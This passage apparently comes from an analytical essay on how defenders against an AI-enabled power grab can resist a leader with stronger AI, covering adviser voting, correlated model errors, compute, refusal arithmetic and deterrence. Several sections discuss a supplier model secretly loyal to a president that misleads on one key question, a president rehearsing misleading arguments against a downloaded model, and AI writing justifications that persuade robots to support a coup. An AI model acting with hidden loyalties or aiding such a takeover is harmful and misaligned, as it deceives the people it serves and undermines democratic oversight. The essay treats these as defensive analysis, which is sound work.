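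On the Colombian exam, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong tended to make the same mistake. On average, 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Choosing better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture.

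But the governor does not have to follow the majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses the votes of 28 models and argues that the best voting rule depends on how the models' errors coincide and how much harm each kind of error does. Obeying an unlawful order could end the constitution, while checking a lawful one with a human lawyer takes an afternoon. She could therefore consult a lawyer whenever even one adviser objects.

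With three independent advisers who are each right 75% of the time, at least one would object to an unlawful order 98% of the time, but at least one would also object to a lawful order 58% of the time. If the president's argument cut their accuracy on an unlawful order to 40%, at least one would still object 78% of the time, whereas a majority would object only 35% of the time. Correlated errors would reduce this protection, but relying on a single objection requires far less accuracy from each adviser than relying on a majority vote.

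She should also collect the advisers' answers before they talk to one another. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical models, advisers in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models from different developers. The advisers in those panels also had different invented personalities, so the gain may not be due to the mix of models. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from enlarging a panel from three to seven.

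### A strong adviser or an independent one

The governor might get better advice from the president's own supplier, if she could trust it. Suppose the supplier's model is right 95% of the time when it isn't misleading her, and her open model is right 75% of the time. Let q be the probability that the supplier's model is secretly loyal to the president and would mislead her on the one question that matters. It then gives the right answer with probability (1 − q) × 95%, which is lower than 75% once q exceeds about 21%. If the president's arguments have cut her open model's accuracy to 40%, the supplier's model remains the better choice until q exceeds about 58%.

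A weak honest adviser can thus be the better one, but only if it withstands the president's arguments reasonably well. It is hard to estimate q from an adviser's record, because a disloyal adviser could answer ordinary questions excellently for years and mislead her only once. Using both advisers would help, because she could take any disagreement between them to a lawyer.

A supplier can influence a dispute without planting a hidden loyalty in its model. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for. Even if the president and the governor rented the same model, the supplier could let it write a persuasive speech for one but not the other.

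Open weights solve part of this, because the supplier no longer controls a model that the governor has downloaded, and her staff can retrain it if it refuses to argue her case. But the developer could have slanted the model's answers or planted a loyalty in it before release. If the developer distilled it from the leading company's model, it might also share that model's blind spots. Even an honest model can be wrong, as the invented Colombian provisions show.

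Openness also helps the president, who can download the same model and test arguments on it. Suppose each misleading legal argument his AI writes has a 1% chance of fooling her adviser. After 300 attempts, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The supplier of a hosted model might notice someone testing hundreds of variations, but nobody can see what he does with a downloaded copy.

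She could make this harder by keeping her choice of model secret and giving it instructions and documents he has not seen. She could also use models from different developers, so that he needs an argument that fools all of them, though their shared errors would make that easier than it sounds. A lawyer on her staff is harder to rehearse against, because the president cannot try 300 arguments on a private copy of the lawyer.

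## Coordination, computing power and the ability to impose costs

The governor cannot stop the president alone, however good the advice she gets. She needs police chiefs to keep taking her orders, other governors to refuse the same demand and judges to hear her case quickly, and each of them wants to know what the others will do. Whether they succeed depends partly on their AI, but also on who works for the president, who owns the computers and what he would lose if his attempt failed.

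### What people need to know before they refuse

Suppose ten regional commanders all oppose a coup, but each will disobey only if he thinks at least five of the other nine will too. If he gives each colleague a 40% chance of disobeying, independently of the rest, the chance that five or more will is 27%, so he probably obeys. If a newspaper publishes enough refusals to raise his estimate for each colleague to 70%, the chance that five or more will disobey rises to 90%. If the plotters lower his estimate to 20% with a false announcement, that chance falls to 2%.

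To count on his colleagues to resist a coup, a commander has to know that most of them oppose it and that they know this too. Otherwise he will expect them to obey out of ignorance. A public broadcast spreads this knowledge better than separate private messages, and it works better if it comes from someone soldiers already listen to. In Singh's study of coups, attempts by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and attempts by the lowest ranks less than a third of the time.

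Defenders have often stopped power grabs with ordinary technology. When four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle went on air and ordered soldiers to disobey them. Conscripts heard him on cheap transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, members of parliament used their phones to call one another and the public to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. In both cases the message got through and people believed it, so better radios or phones would have added little.

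These cases make coordination look like a threshold task, and secure messaging has a threshold as well. A phone can encrypt a message so that nobody without the key can read it in a useful amount of time, even with far more computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

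A leader with better AI would go around the encryption. He could break into the phones themselves, shut down the network or imitate a commander's voice, and the outcome would then depend on how defenders' capabilities compared with his. Some protections work against any imitation, but only if people arrange them beforehand. For example, commanders who agreed on a password in person can use it to test a suspicious call, provided none of them has given it away.

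### How many people have to refuse

The best-known numbers on mass refusal come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan thought the main reason was that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, including some whom the regime relies on. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, which would be about 12 million people in the United States.

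Chenoweth has since found two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and warns against treating the figure as a law. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, and fewer than 34% succeeded in the 2010s. Other researchers dispute how peaceful the successful campaigns were. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many of the movements that brought down authoritarian governments included riots. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because millions of people may join a campaign only once the regime looks weak.

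Most of these campaigns lasted months or years, whereas a power grab may be over in days. The Kapp Putsch of March 1920 is a closer comparison. Wolfgang Kapp and his allies occupied Berlin with troops, and the German government fled. Workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold the capital but too few people willing to run the country for him, and he gave up after four days.

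### When AI fills the posts

Forethought warns that civil disobedience and strikes might stop working once a regime can replace the people who refuse. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let n be the share of posts a regime needs to keep filled, a the share that obedient AI systems fill, and r the share of the remaining human staff who refuse to work. The regime then has

a + (1 − a)(1 − r)

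of its posts filled. Refusal stops it when this falls below n, which happens when

r > (1 − n) / (1 − a).

Suppose the regime needs 60% of its posts filled.

| Posts filled by obedient AI | Share of human staff who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | Over 40% |
| 20% | Over 50% |
| 40% | Over 67% |
| 50% | Over 80% |
| 60% or more | Refusal cannot stop the regime |

If a walkout can stop a ministry with 100 posts only by leaving more than 40 of them empty, then once AI fills half the posts, 41 of the 50 remaining employees have to walk out. If 30 of those 50 are loyal to the minister, at most 20 will, and the walkout fails. A leader who knows which employees are likely to refuse can automate their posts first, so refusal may become ineffective well before AI fills 60% of the posts.

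The formula treats all posts as interchangeable, which overstates the leader's strength. A regime that has automated every tax office still needs the electricity grid, so the calculation has to be done separately for each essential service. Refusal can succeed in whichever of these services is least automated, and AI can take over paperwork sooner than it can repair a substation. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 after mass production. Much of the defenders' remaining leverage might then last only until a leader had enough robots.

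The army is a weaker point for defenders. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader would therefore need to automate only enough units to take the capital, rather than 60% of the army, if the rest stayed in barracks.

Taxpayers could also lose leverage. Forethought compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If AI companies paid 90% of a government's revenue, a tax strike by everyone else could withhold only the other 10%.

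Fewer human employees need to refuse if some of the AI systems refuse too. Suppose the ministry has automated half its posts with systems from two suppliers, 25 posts each, and one supplier has trained its systems to reject unlawful orders. Those 25 posts fall vacant when the minister gives such an order, and refusals from 16 of the 50 human employees are then enough to stop him. Copies of the same model will usually behave alike, so a ministry with one supplier would get either 50 refusals or none.

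Forethought recommends arrangements that would preserve this kind of refusal in an army:

- Lower-ranking officers each control a small group of robots, so a general can command many robots only through many people.
- Large groups of robots act only after several people approve the order, and a court may be able to veto it.
- Human soldiers alone deal with insurrections by citizens at home. (Forethought is less sure about this one.)
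- Officers can shut the robots down remotely with a switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.

Defenders don't need AI as good as the leader's for any of these measures, but legislators have to require them before the army buys the robots. Forethought expects that military leaders could still use AI to write legal justifications that persuade law-abiding robots to support a coup. Better AI would help them find a justification that worked.

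### Copies and speed

People with the same model can have very unequal amounts of inference compute, which determines how many copies they can run, how fast the copies work and how long each copy reasons.

Open models can require a lot of hardware to run. The files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, even with each parameter stored in only four or five bits. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's configuration for offering the model to users lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. A common software package for running models calls for at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy use. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

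Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price per chip, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million, which a parliament could afford but few newspapers could. A leader with the whole cluster could run the same model on more than 1,500 sets of 64 chips and test 1,500 plans while the parliament examined one.

Extra computing power also allows repeated attempts, which can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 tried to take over a simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. If attempts are independent, ten attempts by Kimi K3 have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by the strongest closed models. But in a harder test, which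 required working attacks on 41 flaws in a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. Nothing suggests that ten times as many attempts would have made up the difference. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer could not do.

Defenders would usually have less computing power than the leader, so they could rarely use it to make up for a weaker model. They would have to choose which records to check. Suppose the leader's AI workforce produces records a hundred times faster than a legislature's machines can check them, so the staff check a random 1%. If 50 records reveal a plot, the staff have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them. If 300 do, the chance is 95%. A larger model might understand each record better but would check fewer of them with the same chips,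 so a smaller model could be better for the first pass.

### Keeping a model running

Woodward and Rogoyski, who teach at the University of Surrey, write that having a model's weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for a country that wants a reliable fallback. They are writing about governments that depend on American or Chinese AI, not about coups. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers who used them through the big cloud companies lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store open weights locally, own enough machines to run them, and regularly practise switching to them.

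They estimate that a national facility for this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a country's language or public services would cost a few million more. Frontier training is much less accessible, since the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for it. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much electricity as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

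A fixed level of capability, though, keeps getting cheaper to reach. Better training methods alone cut the computing power needed to about an eighth in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, and that this is good enough for much routine cyber defence, such as sorting logs and reviewing code. But they call this "a floor, not parity", because attackers keep getting better models too.

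An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that publishing a model's weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Other companies then run the model for customers, who can lose access as easily as customers of a closed model.

A national facility would not help much if the head of state were the plotter, because it would belong to his government. A parliament or supreme court would need machines under its own control, or a share of a facility in a friendly country. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend shared regional facilities for small states, which cannot each afford their own. An opposition could use such a facility during a coup only while it stayed connected.

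Anyone limited to a single server or graphics processor can only run models well behind the best, though Inkling-Small, a fairly capable open model, runs on one high-end chip. A newsroom preparing for an emergency should test its tasks on the model its own machine can run, because results from a model that needs 64 chips would be a poor guide to how the smaller one performs.

### Copying the leader's strategy

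Defenders might have AI as good as the leader's but far fewer chips, soldiers and dollars. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think they could still keep what they have, though it is about people competing with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it with an extra move.

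If the world's resources were divided among 100 groups of equal size and skill, each could expect to end up with 1% of the influence, because their shares must add up to 100%. If one group is hostile, the other 99 can together expect 99%. By the same reasoning, a minority with 20% of the resources can expect 20% of the influence, because it can copy any strategy the majority uses on a smaller scale. If this is right, defenders need AI as good as the leader's but do not need to match his other resources.

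The argument fails when the defenders' AI is weaker, because that AI may not think of the leader's strategy, recognise it in time or be able to carry it out. If the leader's influence keeps growing faster than the defenders', an initial majority only delays the leader's dominance. Suppose the defenders start with 60% of the influence in a country, but the ratio of the leader's influence to theirs doubles each round. Their share falls to 43% after one round, 27% after two and 16% after three.

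Equal AI may not be enough. Christiano presents the idea that it is enough as an assumption that could fail, for example because people may have to give up some performance to get AI they can trust, or because they are physically vulnerable in ways that AI systems are not.

Defenders against a power grab cannot copy a secret plan until they discover it, and a court cannot answer bribery with bribery. Some strategies also do not work on a smaller scale. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a group with 1% of a country's wealth cannot train 1% of a model and get 1% of the benefit.

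The argument also concerns what each group gets on average. For a group with 30% of the resources, an expected share of 30% could mean a secure 30%, or a 30% chance of getting everything. Coups are closer to the second case, because one side usually commands the army afterwards. Defenders with equal AI and 30% of the resources would then lose seven times out of ten. Institutions that divide power can make the outcome less extreme. In a federal country, for example, a governor might keep her own police and budget after a defeat in the capital.

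### Deterrence and the nuclear precedent

As Buterin argued, defenders can deter an attacker without being sure of stopping him, if failure would cost him enough. Suppose success is worth V to a plotter, failure would cost him C, and he succeeds with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile for him only if

p > C / (V + C).

Someone who would lose as much from a failed power grab as he would gain from a successful one needs a better than even chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If he would lose nine times as much as he would gain, he needs a chance above 90%. Courts that would certainly imprison him if he failed can therefore deter him even if his AI is much better than theirs, as long as he expects them to survive a failed attempt.

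Other states can also make a power grab harder to sustain, even without frontier AI of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the world depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips themselves. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could cut off a regime that had seized power. Its existing chips would keep working, though, so a cutoff would hurt a regime that hoped to stay ahead for years far more than a plotter who needed an AI advantage for only a week.

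Nuclear strategy is the clearest earlier case of people arguing that an absolute level of capability was enough. During the Cold War, supporters of sufficiency held that a country needed only enough warheads to devastate an attacker with those that survived its attack, while supporters of superiority wanted more than the opponent had. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his analysts estimated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union.

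| Warheads that reach their targets | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

McNamara's analysts concluded that about 400 warheads were enough, however many warheads the Soviet Union had. Additional warheads would have barely increased industrial damage, because the Soviet Union had a limited number of cities worth attacking.

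The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disputed this in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). In 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, he found that the side with more warheads got what it wanted more than half the time, compared with about one time in six for the side with fewer. He argued that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks in a crisis. The sample is small, and stronger states may choose their crises more carefully. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 military threats and found that nuclear states were no better than others at getting their way.

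Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a different objection in *The End of MAD?* (2006), which modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found a good chance that it would destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. American missiles had become more accurate, while Russia's forces had shrunk and aged. The number of surviving warheads Russia needed had not changed, but the number it needed before an attack depended on how good American forces were. Many strategists doubted that the result mattered, because an American president would have had to risk losing several cities if the plan did not work perfectly.

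Defenders against a power grab must survive the leader's first move. A leader can arrest the people who would organise a strike, close their accounts and seize their computers. An AI model stored on a judge's own computer may survive this, as might a list of commanders that several newspapers already hold, but a subscription to a better model probably would not.

Resisting a power grab differs from nuclear deterrence in other ways. A warhead that reaches its target does the same damage however many warheads the other side has. Evidence against a plotter does less damage if his AI can discredit it, and a labor strike does less if his AI can do the strikers' work. Nuclear states also threaten each other's countries, while defenders share a country with the plotter and can threaten only him and his allies. Finally, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, but nobody outside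 can measure how capable a plotter's unreleased AI is. He may not know himself, so he could try to seize power when his chances are poor.
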